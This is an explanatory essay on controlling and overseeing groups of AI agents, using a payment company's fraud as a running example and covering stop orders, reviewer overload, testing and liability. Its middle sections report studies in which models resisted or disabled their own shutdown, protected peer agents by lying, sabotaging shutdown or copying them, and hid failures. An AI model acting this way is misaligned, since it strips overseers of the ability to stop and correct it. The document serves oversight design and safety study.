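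### Which vetoes people should keep

The payment company can give its agents vetoes fairly freely, because wrongly blocking an invoice usually causes only a short delay. It should be more careful about who can overrule a veto. If an agent can refuse a payment but only a person can reverse the refusal, a deceived agent can hold up a payment but can't force one through.

People should also keep a veto over actions that nobody can undo and over the points where one mistake leads to many others. At this company, that means large transfers, new bank accounts, and changes to the controls themselves, such as the 10,000-euro limit or the list of approvers. An agent that could edit the list could remove whoever had refused it. Requiring human approval for much more would overload the reviewers.

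Any one authorised member of staff should be able to stop the agents, even though a payment needs more than one approval, and no agent should be able to block a stop. Suppose five members of staff may order a stop, and each is reachable 80% of the time, independently of the others. If all five must agree, the company can stop its agents promptly only 33% of the time, compared with 99.97% if any one of them may order it. A missed stop may let a fraud continue all weekend, which is worse than the payment delays caused by a mistaken one. The company can reasonably wait for several people to agree before restarting the agents.

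### What a stop order has to reach

Suppose an employee discovers the stranger's fraud at noon and switches off the payment agent. Two helper agents that it started to match invoices with delivery notes are still running. Forty approved invoices are in a queue, and a scheduled job will send overdue ones to the bank at midnight. The access key for the bank still works, and three transfers have already gone out.

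*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a coordinated shutdown for agents under test that would cover most of this. A controller checks records of what the agents have started, then cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. It also stops the agents that support the evaluation and any programs they have launched. The agents must not be able to alter the records or the controller. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated work too.

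The company should probably revoke the payment key first. The bank's software will then refuse every new transfer, including any from a helper nobody knew about, while staff find and stop the agents still running. In Besanson's design, withdrawing an agent's authority also cuts off every agent further down the chain, but only if each tool checks the authority of the whole chain. A helper can keep using any tool that accepts the helper's own key.

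Transfers already at the bank are harder to stop. *Safe AI Evaluation* acknowledges that a shutdown can't necessarily undo an effect outside the owner's control. Stopping can also create a new mistake. If the payment agent sends a transfer and stops before recording it, the invoice will look unpaid after a restart, and the supplier may get the money twice. If each payment has a unique number, the bank can prevent this by refusing any number it has already seen.

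Whoever stops the agents also has to deal with what they wrote. The stranger's supplier record is still in the database, and restarted agents would trust it as before. The owner may be unable to remove some of what the agents wrote. HotNews.ro's *OpenAI a ascuns un atac în roi comis de agenți AI*, which draws on a Reuters investigation, describes researchers' claim that OpenAI agents took over a German website in May 2026 and used it as a message board for other agents. OpenAI responded that it couldn't comment properly on a report it had not seen. If the claim is right, switching off the agents would not have removed their messages.

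An owner must also know about an action to stop it. HotNews.ro reports that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, went undetected for more than a week.

### Orphans, expiry times and population caps

An orphan is a helper that keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped. The term comes from operating systems. Orphans can keep using their permissions even though no agent is waiting for their results.

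The usual remedy is recursive shutdown, which means stopping an agent, every agent it started, every agent those started, and so on. If an agent starts three helpers, each helper starts three more, and each of those starts another three, there are 40 agents in total (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). If the records omit one of the first three helpers, a recursive shutdown misses it and the 12 agents below it. The list of helpers should also be stored outside the memory of the agent that started them, because it could be lost when that agent stops. The software also needs to block the creation of new agents before it begins stopping existing ones, or a surviving agent may replace helpers as fast as the shutdown removes them.

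Expiry times stop agents that are missing from the list. The company could let every agent run for 15 minutes unless its control software renews the permission. It could then stop all the agents by ending the renewals. But if an agent in its fourteenth minute can start a helper with a fresh 15 minutes, and the helper can do the same, the chain may never end. A helper's time must therefore run out no later than that of the agent that started it. The drawback, as with short-lived permissions, is that every agent depends on the renewal software.

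A population cap limits how many agents can run at once. It has to apply to the total, because a limit of three helpers per agent would still have allowed the 40 agents above, and one more level would make 121. As with the shared spending counter, software outside the models has to keep the count and handle requests one at a time. The cap limits how many agents a shutdown has to find and how much they can do before it stops them, but the cap itself doesn't stop any agent that is already running.

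### Why stopping only the checker can be worse than stopping nothing

Suppose the company learns that its approval agent has been accepting some fake invoices. To avoid late fees, the company had set its software to pay any invoice under 10,000 euros if the approval agent raised no objection within a day. If the company switches off the agent, the software will pay every invoice under 10,000 euros after a day, including any fake ones the agent would have caught.

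Suppose fraudsters send ten fake invoices a day for 5,000 euros each, and the approval agent misses 20% of them. The company loses 10,000 euros a day if it leaves every agent running, and 50,000 if it stops only the approval agent. If it stops the payment agent, it loses nothing more, except through transfers already with the bank.

The mistake was to treat silence as approval. If the payment software requires explicit approval for each invoice, new invoices wait when the approval agent stops. Someone still has to clear the queue of invoices that the approval agent approved earlier. The company should therefore stop the agent that moves the money before the agent that checks it, and restart them in the opposite order.

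### Models that resist their own shutdown

All of this assumes that agents don't interfere with the shutdown, an assumption several research groups have tested. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

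Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines the reasoning of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same kind of test. It attributes the model's resistance to a misguided attempt to finish the task, and reports that the resistance vanished when the prompt gave shutdown clear priority.

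One commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* disputed that explanation, arguing that a model might see staying on as useful for many goals but not important enough to override an explicit instruction. Both explanations predict the same behaviour when instructions are clear. They differ on what a model would do if it had a stronger reason to continue, which this test doesn't measure.

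Thorstad thinks the evidence is too weak to show that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It comes from a single study of one harmless task, the persistent resistance came mostly from one model, and better instructions reduced it further. These are good objections to a claim about catastrophe, but a company worried about its bank account doesn't need to prove a claim that strong.

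A newer test, run in October 2026 by the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI, found a similar pattern in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, also using mathematics problems. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, the model disabled the shutdown in 39% of runs after a warning alone, and in 2.56% when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so its normal behaviour may differ.

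A 2.56% chance that an agent interferes with its own shutdown matters more in a group. If 20 agents each interfere at that rate independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9744^20, or about 40%. Copies of one model probably wouldn't behave independently. The whole group would comply more often, but when one copy resisted, others would be more likely to resist too.

### Models that protect other models

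The usual definition of the shutdown problem concerns one agent and its own off switch. In a version by Elliott Thornley that Thorstad discusses, the agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to cause or prevent the button press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. An agent could meet these three conditions and still prevent someone from shutting down a different agent.

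Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested whether AI models would protect another AI agent from being shut down. Toback (2026), in *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That*, describes the test's fictional company, where following an order would shut down or delete the other agent. The researchers told the models about past interactions with this agent but never asked them to protect it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes protected it anyway, by giving false information, interfering with the shutdown or trying to copy the agent elsewhere. Rates of this behavior reached 99% and were higher when the other agent had been cooperative.

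Models also treated their own shutdown differently when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of runs with a peer present and 1% of runs alone, according to The Jerusalem Post. An owner who had tested the model only without a peer would have concluded that it almost never resisted.

A team from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford found lower but still substantial rates. Across 17 models, agents sabotaged a partner's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control runs, as etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports. The agents had no task to finish, only an instruction to explore their environment, so Google DeepMind's explanation for Gemini doesn't fit well here. Some agents used emotional language and spoke of murder, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt*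 (2026). The Californian researchers suggest that models may be reproducing human patterns of protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents, but neither study establishes which explanation is correct.

In the Stuttgart experiments, agents sabotaged shutdown more often when there were more of them and when the shutdown seemed more final. An explicit ban reduced sabotage but didn't eliminate it. Presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably, and giving the agents an unrelated task stopped it almost entirely. That is reassuring for most of the payment company's agents, which have invoices to process. But sabotage increased again when the agent's own task triggered the shutdown, which is the situation of an orchestrator that has to switch off a faulty worker.

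Such an orchestrator might be able to protect its worker without tampering with the off switch. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports the researchers' warning that agents may be reluctant to recommend shutdowns or flag failures. An owner who relies on one agent's reports to decide whether to stop another could therefore see no reason to act.

*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes hiding from each agent which model the others run on. This may help, since the Stuttgart team found less sabotage when the agent facing shutdown was unfamiliar. But the Californian models responded to a history of cooperation, which agents could recognise without knowing a model's name. The company could go further by having a member of staff order a stop and ordinary software carry it out, because a fixed program has no history with the agents it switches off.

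Agents shouldn't have the power to stop one another on their own initiative either. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that during a long task in Fangcun's tests, the DeepSeek model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. In the payment company, an agent trying to free up memory might stop the program that checks invoices.

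## Can people still review, test and answer for what the agents do?

A stop order only helps if someone notices that the agents need stopping. When the payment company had one agent, an employee could follow its work by reading its requests and, if something looked odd, its log. With several agents, she has more to read, and some of what she needs to know is in exchanges between agents that never appear in a request for approval.

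### More approvals than a person can judge

Suppose one agent sends an employee 40 decisions a day and she needs three minutes to judge each, or two hours in total. Ten such agents would send her 400 decisions, which would take 20 hours. To finish them in an eight-hour day, she could spend only 72 seconds on each. She may also need to know how the agents affected one another, and ten agents form 45 pairs. With 20 agents, the number of decisions doubles, but the number of pairs more than quadruples to 190.

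A reviewer will probably run out of attention before she runs out of time. Reid and colleagues describe how automation bias leads reviewers to stop forming their own view of each case, how approval fatigue from repeated requests leads them to approve by reflex, and how they may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. This decline can go unnoticed for a long time, because nothing visibly fails until someone approves a bad decision.

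Research on older systems found evidence of both effects. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed more events than people without one. They also sometimes followed the aid's wrong advice even though their other instruments contradicted it. In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of software that warns clinicians about unsafe prescriptions, and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of the warnings. Many of the overrides were reasonable because the warnings were irrelevant, but people learn to dismiss all warnings when they keep getting irrelevant ones. Neither study involved AI agents, so the payment company can't use these figures to predict how many bad invoices its staff would approve.

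A faster reviewer wouldn't entirely solve the problem. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who argue that it is circular to rely on people to monitor systems meant to improve on human performance. If an agent compares an invoice with a long contract in seconds, an employee can either repeat the comparison, which cancels most of the time saved, or trust the agent.

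### Why complete logs may not explain a decision

Suppose all three of the company's original agents kept perfect logs during the stranger's fraud. The records agent's log shows an email from a new supplier and a new record. The approval agent's log shows an invoice under 10,000 euros that matched a supplier on file. The payment agent's log shows an approved invoice and a transfer to the account on record. Each log looks normal on its own, so someone would have to put all three together to notice that the invoice and the account number came from the same stranger.

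With one agent, the email, the invoice and the transfer would have been in one log, in order. With three, staff can join the logs only if every agent records the same reference number for the same piece of work. Reid and colleagues add that planning and discussion may be spread over many handoffs, so even a reviewer who understands each entry may struggle to work out what the system did.

Logs also record what the agents wrote, but a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it follows. Reid and colleagues still consider this reasoning some of the best evidence available, partly because models can't solve certain tasks without writing out particular steps. They warn that it may not stay readable. Training agents to work efficiently could make their reasoning and messages impossible for people to follow, and the payment company could do little about that because it doesn't train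 the models.

One of their suggestions is to log both the information each agent received and what the agent inferred from it. The approval agent's log might then have included "treated the supplier as verified because a record exists", which was the mistake. But this entry would be the model's own account of its reasoning, so it could be wrong.

### What makes review workable

The most effective remedy is to send people fewer decisions. If software could safely clear 60% of the 400 daily requests, the share of IT requests that Dayos automated, the remaining 160 would take eight hours to review. Reid and colleagues would still send people any action that is irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar or visible outside the company.

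Sorting requests by risk works less well with a group of agents, because the software usually scores one action at a time. Creating a supplier record is easy to reverse, and paying a 9,000-euro invoice to a supplier on file is routine, so the stranger's fraud might never have reached a person. The score for a payment therefore has to reflect how the supplier got into the records.

The company can also limit the number of decisions each reviewer handles. If an employee can concentrate on approvals for five hours a day and each takes three minutes, her daily limit is 100. Reid and colleagues want the system to respond when the load exceeds the limit by slowing down, pausing less urgent agents or bringing in more reviewers. They would also track how long requests wait, in addition to the measures of reviewers' behaviour that IMDA suggests. Such limits are unpopular because the agents can then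 work only as fast as the people reviewing them, and they don't work if managers waive them whenever the queue grows.

The company can test whether reviewers catch errors by adding fake invoices to the queue, blocking any payment on them, and counting how many the reviewers refuse. It can also have someone recheck old decisions without time pressure and compare the results with what reviewers decided under a normal workload. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 fakes, her true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32% (a 95% confidence interval). So a small test will expose a reviewer who approves everything, but it can't distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

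Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, and fraudulent invoices are even rarer than that. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people so that they stay in practice.

The company can make exchanges between agents readable by having them hand over work on a form with fixed fields, such as the task, the sender, the receiver and the relevant facts. A form for a new supplier might include the source of the bank account number. A reviewer who sees "email, today" in that field has a reason to check the number by phone, and she doesn't need to read three logs to find it. A model would still fill in the form, so software should copy fields like the date and source from the original records where it can.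 To check whether the forms work, the company can ask reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a finished case. Reid and colleagues propose measuring how accurate the reviewers are, how long they take and which handoffs they miss.

AI agents could also monitor other agents. Kolt calls this promising but potentially perilous, since the monitors have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch, and people may become less vigilant when monitors are in place. The payment company could use a monitor to decide which requests its staff see first. If the monitor also approved requests by itself, it would be one more approval agent, with the same problem of shared mistakes.

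### Agents that pass separately and fail together

Testing should reduce the burden on reviewers by finding faults before the agents start work. But Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily a safe group.

In an example from their 2026 report, a contractor asks a company chatbot for flights to a conference in Sydney and a hotel for two nights. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate plain-text summary that doesn't mention the departure airport or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, because most travellers are, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Testers examining the chatbot alone would have found its summary accurate, and the booking agent would have booked the right flights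 if they had given it complete requests.

When testers test an agent on its own, they choose its inputs. In use, its inputs come from other agents and may be incomplete or wrong in ways the testers didn't think of. The payment company could test its approval agent on thousands of invoices, using supplier records that staff had carefully prepared, and never learn what the agent does with a record based on a fraudster's email.

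Some problems also take time to appear. Suppose the approval agent returns any invoice without a delivery date, and the records agent fills in a likely date and sends it back. Both agents might pass a test that covers only one exchange. After a week, the records would contain hundreds of invented dates, and other agents would rely on them.

### What a test of the whole system involves

To find such faults, the company has to run all the agents together for many rounds, with the same models, instructions, permissions and links they will have in real use. It needs a copy of the supplier database and a fake bank, so that the agents can act without moving real money. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with few agents and few possible actions, and adding more as the results justify it.

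They also recommend injecting faults to see whether the group keeps a fault from spreading, recovers from it or makes it worse. The payment company could run the following tests.

| Injected fault | Example | Safe result |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is unavailable | The approval agent doesn't answer | The invoice waits |
| An agent passes on corrupted data | Two digits of an account number are the wrong way round | The payment stops because the number doesn't match the contract |
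| A response arrives late | The bank confirms a transfer an hour later than usual | The payment agent doesn't send it again |
| Two tools disagree | The warehouse system and the delivery note give different quantities | The invoice goes to a person |
| A message is incomplete | An invoice doesn't specify a currency | The agent asks instead of assuming euros |

The tester should check whether the final result is what the company wanted, as well as whether each agent did its own part. Where possible, software should check the result using facts, such as whether money reached an account that isn't in any contract, because a model that grades the test may miss the same problems as the agents.

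### How much a pass is worth

Testing every combination of faults soon becomes impractical. If each of ten agents can be working, slow or unavailable, there are 59,049 combinations (3^10). The same group can behave differently from one run to the next, so the company would have to repeat each test. A more realistic plan covers normal operation, the 20 cases with one faulty agent and the 180 cases with two. At 30 runs each, these 201 cases take 6,030 runs. This plan would miss any failure that occurs only when three or more agents are faulty at once.

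The test conditions will also differ from real ones. Reid and colleagues point out that agents adapt to their surroundings and to each other, and that the agents and the links between them may change after the test. It is also unclear where the system ends. If employees can edit the supplier database, their habits affect what the agents do, so a test would have to simulate them. Reid and colleagues conclude that there is a wide gap between what current tests measure and what happens in use, which undermines judgments about whether a system is fit for its purpose.

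So a failed test is much more informative than a passed one. Whole-system tests are probably better for comparing designs than for predicting losses. If the company's three agents pay twice as many fake invoices as its old single agent did under the same conditions, that comparison is useful even if both rates are unrealistic.

To narrow the gap, Reid and colleagues advise combining several kinds of evidence and increasing in stages how much damage the agents could do. The payment company could first let its agents process real invoices while staff make the actual payments, and compare the two. It could then let the agents pay known suppliers up to 500 euros, and raise the limit over several months. The company would lose much of the saving it hoped for in those months. It also wouldn't learn how the agents respond to a kind of fraud that nobody attempts during the trial.

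Risk managers have trouble with this approach because they usually approve a list of activities in advance, and nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do. Reid and colleagues write that this keeps many agents from getting beyond the experimental stage. They suggest that companies might treat an agent more like an apprentice, giving it more responsibility as it builds a good record. They acknowledge that the comparison fails in one respect, because an agent, unlike an apprentice, can't answer for what it does.

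### What caused the outcome and who authorised it

After a loss, the company needs to know which agent caused it and on whose authority that agent acted. Reid and colleagues call these causal attribution and principal attribution. The cause and the authority can lie with different parties. In the stranger's fraud, the records agent may have made the mistake that led to the loss, but the head of purchasing had authorised it to accept new suppliers by email.

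Principal attribution is the easier of the two when one company owns all the agents. It fails when agents share a service account, when one agent works for several people and nobody records whose request it was handling, or when the identity system doesn't link agents to a responsible person. For example, if accounts and purchasing both use the approval agent, its log may show that it approved an invoice but not for which department. The company can prevent this by recording the agent instance and the principal for every task, and Reid and colleagues say mature standards for this already exist.

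Finding the cause of a harm is harder when several agents are involved. The records may be incomplete, or complete but too difficult to interpret. In some cases, no single step caused the harm.

### Experiments on finding the cause

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the cause of a failure from the log. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The agents had to answer questions using steps such as searching the web and reading files.

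They needed a definition of the cause. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a run τ in which agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep all the earlier steps and adjust the later ones to follow correctly from it. Call the new run τ(i,t). The mistake is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

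Three experts spent a total of 84 hours applying this definition by hand, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their answers. The models then tried by reading the whole log, going through it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. At best, they named the right agent 53.5% of the time and found the right step 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. On the one system that engineers had designed by hand, which had five agents and long logs, the best method found the right step 8.77% of the time.

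Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, suspected that incomplete logs were part of the problem. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received, and they judged that this made at least 21% of its cases impossible to settle reliably. They collected 220 new failures with complete records and a working copy of each system, so that an investigator could change a step and run the system again.

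| Evidence available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: agents' outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues: agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues: complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues: complete records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The payment company should therefore log what its agents receive as well as what they send. Even then, across 20 losses, such a tool would identify the right agent about 13 times and the right step about six times. That could help an investigator decide where to look first, but it would be a poor basis for blaming anyone, especially since random guessing among three agents would be right a third of the time.

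Newer methods are still markedly worse at finding the step that caused a failure than the agent responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports this for every method it compared on Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a method can get better at one task without getting better at the other, because if the responsible agent acted ten times, a method can name the right agent and still pick any of nine wrong steps. According to *DCFA* (2026), existing methods do worse on long records, where people most need help.

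A more promising approach is to tell the tool what a correct run looks like. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, a system that has a model write rules a correct run should satisfy. It then checks every step against those rules and gives any violations to a second model. The payment company could write some of the rules itself. For example, a rule that every account number must match a signed contract would flag the records agent's mistake.

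These experiments don't show that groups are much harder to investigate than single agents. One of Chen and colleagues' three systems was a coding agent working alone, where the task was to find which part of it (such as planning or tool use) had failed. Their standard method found the right step in 29.6% of those cases, compared with 30.6% and 30.8% for the two multi-agent systems. The length and vagueness of the records may matter more than the number of agents, although the owner of a single agent does know which agent to switch off.

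The two studies also assign blame differently. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive error, which in the stranger's fraud would be the new supplier record. Chen and colleagues don't count a mistake as decisive if a later agent had the job of catching it, and they blame that later agent instead. Under this rule, the approval agent caused the fraud if its instructions include checking new suppliers; otherwise the records agent did. Both rules are sensible, but they show that finding the cause depends partly on what each agent was supposed to do, so a company that never wrote that down can't settle the question by reading logs.

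### Harm with no decisive step

Suppose the company has 100,000 euros in its account on Monday and owes 60,000 in salaries on Friday. During the week, its payment agents pay nine genuine, overdue invoices of 5,000 euros each. On Friday the account holds 55,000 euros, which is not enough to pay the salaries.

No agent made a mistake, since every invoice was real, approved and due. The salaries would have gone through if any one of the nine payments had waited until the following week, so an investigator could call every payment the cause, or none of them. Blaming the first payment would be arbitrary, because the account held the most money at that point.

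Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and say that investigators can attribute the harm only to all the agents together. Better logs don't help, because the investigator already knows everything that happened. Looking for a missing rule would be more useful, in this case one that sets aside money for salaries. The loss is then a fault in the design, which a person was responsible for.

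### An owner named in advance

Reid and colleagues therefore recommend deciding who will answer for the agents before anything goes wrong. Responsibility can belong to a role, such as the owner of the system or of a particular control, so that it doesn't depend on identifying which agent caused the problem. If the finance director answers for the payment process, she has to deal with the bounced salaries even if no one can tell which payment caused them.

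The company needs an owner for the whole process as well as for each agent. If purchasing owns the records agent, accounts owns the approval agent and the treasurer owns the payment agent, each can show that their own agent worked properly, but nobody answers for how the three work together.

Naming the finance director merely makes her a scapegoat if she can't see how the agents work together, order tests or have the agents stopped. With those powers, she has both the means and a reason to prevent the next loss. Naming her settles who must repair the damage and change the system. Whether she deserves blame is a separate question that depends on what she knew and could have done.

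### What agency law offers

A company's internal arrangements don't bind outsiders, such as a supplier whose money went to a fraudster. Little law has been written for this situation, and the European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, as AIhub notes. Kolt looks for guidance in agency law, the body of rules for people who act on behalf of others. He thinks several of its rules are good models, but he doesn't propose applying the law directly, since it assumes that an agent is a person or an organisation.

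Under agency law, a human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. The agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The consent rule adapts well to software, which can stop an orchestrator from creating helpers without its owner's permission. The responsibility rule adapts poorly, because an orchestrator has no money or reputation to lose. Kolt adds that giving AI agents money so that penalties would matter to them would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to prevent.

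Responsibility therefore has to fall on people and companies. Under the American rules that Kolt draws on, a principal is liable for harm that an agent causes within its actual authority, and for harm that results from the principal's carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent. A carelessness rule like this would cover much of what goes wrong in groups of agents. Nobody authorised the payment company's agents to pay a fraudster, but letting one of them take bank details from an email looks like careless supervision.

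Two features of agency law could let owners escape liability. The first is that liability often depends on how much control the principal has, so a company might reduce its liability by supervising its agents less. The second is that liability for carelessness covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is unpredictable. The limit is a particular problem for groups of agents, because an owner could say that each agent was predictable and only their interaction was a surprise. A court might reasonably ask whether the owner had ever tested them together.

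Kolt suggests dividing liability among the developer of a model, the company that deploys it and the people who use it by looking at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the stranger's fraud, the payment company should bear most of the loss because it chose the links between its agents and could have required a phone call. The developer should bear more of the liability if it knew about a flaw in the model and didn't disclose it.

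### Treating the group as an agent

Christian List, one of the two philosophers behind the result about inconsistent group judgments, makes the more radical proposal that some groups are agents in their own right. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, he says such a group must represent its environment in some way, have goals, and be able to act on the environment in pursuit of them. A company or a state can meet these conditions, but a crowd walking through a square doesn't.

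List cares about this because of the responsibility gap, where harm occurs but no individual is responsible for it. The law already fills some of these gaps, since a company can owe compensation even if none of its managers or employees is personally liable. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* gives the example of contaminated medical products in Britain, where many philosophers would hold the state and the health service culpable as well as the individuals involved. The bounced salaries are a small example of a responsibility gap.

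The payment company's three agents seem to meet List's conditions. They keep a record of suppliers, have the goal of paying genuine invoices, and can move money. But it isn't clear what the company would gain by calling them a group agent. List asks how anyone would punish one. A court can take a company's assets, but the three agents don't have any.

In *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021), List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers the liability to someone else. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* (2022) objects to both conditions. It argues that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because building it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that a transfer can fill a liability gap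 only by relying on rules about group responsibility that people already have independent reasons to accept, so AI would need no special rule.

The objection seems right for a company that owns all its agents. The law already treats the company as a single party that can be sued and made to pay, so no one needs to identify a second group agent inside the accounts department. If the salary payments bounce, the company still owes its employees their wages, whichever of the nine payments came first.

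## What goes wrong only when many agents share authority?

One payment agent working alone would have paid the same nine invoices, and the salaries would still have bounced. The failure therefore didn't depend on having several agents, even though no single agent made a mistake.

A failure is specific to multi-agent systems if one agent with the same authority could not have produced it. Such failures come from interactions between agents. In other failures, the additional agents at most made things worse, by acting on one agent's error or spreading it. An owner can reduce these single-agent errors by using a more reliable model, but that may do nothing for failures that come from interactions, and more capable agents may even find more ways to affect one another.

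In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish risks that groups amplify from failures that can't exist with one agent. They list six ways a group can fail even when one organisation controls every agent. The examples and the answers in the last column apply their list to the payment company.

| Failure | Example | Could one agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading errors | A misread quantity ends up in the records, the approval and the payment | Yes, by building on its own mistake |
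| Communication failure | "Hold this supplier" becomes "hold this invoice" | Partly, if it loses track of its own instructions |
| Monoculture collapse | A forgery fools three copies of one model | Yes, the copies just fail to help |
| Conformity | An agent drops a correct objection because the others disagree | No |
| Wrong assumptions about other agents | Two agents each think the other checks new suppliers | No |
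| Mixed motives | One agent has a target for fast payment and another for cash in the account | No, one agent would have to weigh the targets itself |

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research-funding charity, gives a broader classification that also covers agents with different owners. It sorts failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

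Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Two payment agents might both pay an invoice because neither knows the other has started. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate when they should. If the purchasing department's agent has a target for paying early and the treasurer's agent has a target for cash in the account, one may rush payments out before the other can freeze them. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as agents of competing firms keeping prices high. It doesn't require a secret agreement. It would also include an approval agent that stops questioning the records agent's work because both score better when nothing is held up.

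Hammond and colleagues also give seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of the three:

- Information asymmetries: agents know different things, or can't tell what others know.
- Network effects: links carry errors and influence from one agent to many.
- Selection pressures: training or competition favours agents with unwanted traits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents react to each other's reactions, as when trading programs drive a price down together.
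- Commitment and trust: agents can't make believable promises, or they make threats they can't withdraw.
- Emergent agency: a group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: an attacker can use one agent to reach another, or spread an attack over several agents so that none looks suspicious.

Selection pressure also shapes an agent that works alone, since its developer trained it. The other six mostly depend on someone else knowing something, reacting or joining in. The confused deputy, for example, depends on someone else joining in.

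### Misread handoffs

A handoff between agents can go wrong when the sender leaves something out and the receiver fills the gap with a likely guess. The result looks complete, so nobody asks about it.

Suppose an employee tells the records agent to hold all payments to a supplier until a dispute is settled. The agent writes "on hold, disputed invoice" in the supplier's record. The approval agent thinks this refers to one invoice, so it holds that one and approves the next. A single agent could also misunderstand the employee, but it could still go back to her original instruction, which the approval agent never saw.

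In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to count failures of this kind. Six annotators studied records of seven multi-agent systems working on more than 200 tasks, many of them in programming and mathematics, and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | about 42% | Ignoring the task's requirements, repeating finished steps, not knowing when to stop |
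| Misalignment between agents | about 37% | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input |
| Checking the result | about 21% | Stopping too early, skipping the check or doing it badly |

These are shares of the failures found, so an owner can't use them to estimate how many tasks will fail. They also changed somewhat between editions of the paper.

Cemri and colleagues blame many of the failures on how people organised the systems, not on the underlying models. This partly supports the objection that the failures are mostly poor engineering. An engineer can add a missing stop rule in an afternoon, and its absence doesn't show that groups of agents are inherently unreliable. But when the researchers gave agents clearer roles and changed who talks to whom, many failures remained, although ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company,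 improved by up to about 14%.

The reply seems mostly right about these systems, which used models that are now old. The count has a more basic problem as evidence about groups, because several of the 14 failures need no second agent. An agent working alone can repeat a finished step, forget the start of a conversation, or act against its own reasoning, though the study classifies the last of these as misalignment between agents. Cemri and colleagues also didn't give the same tasks to single agents, so the 37% can't be read as the share of failures the company would avoid by going back to one agent.

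### Cascades

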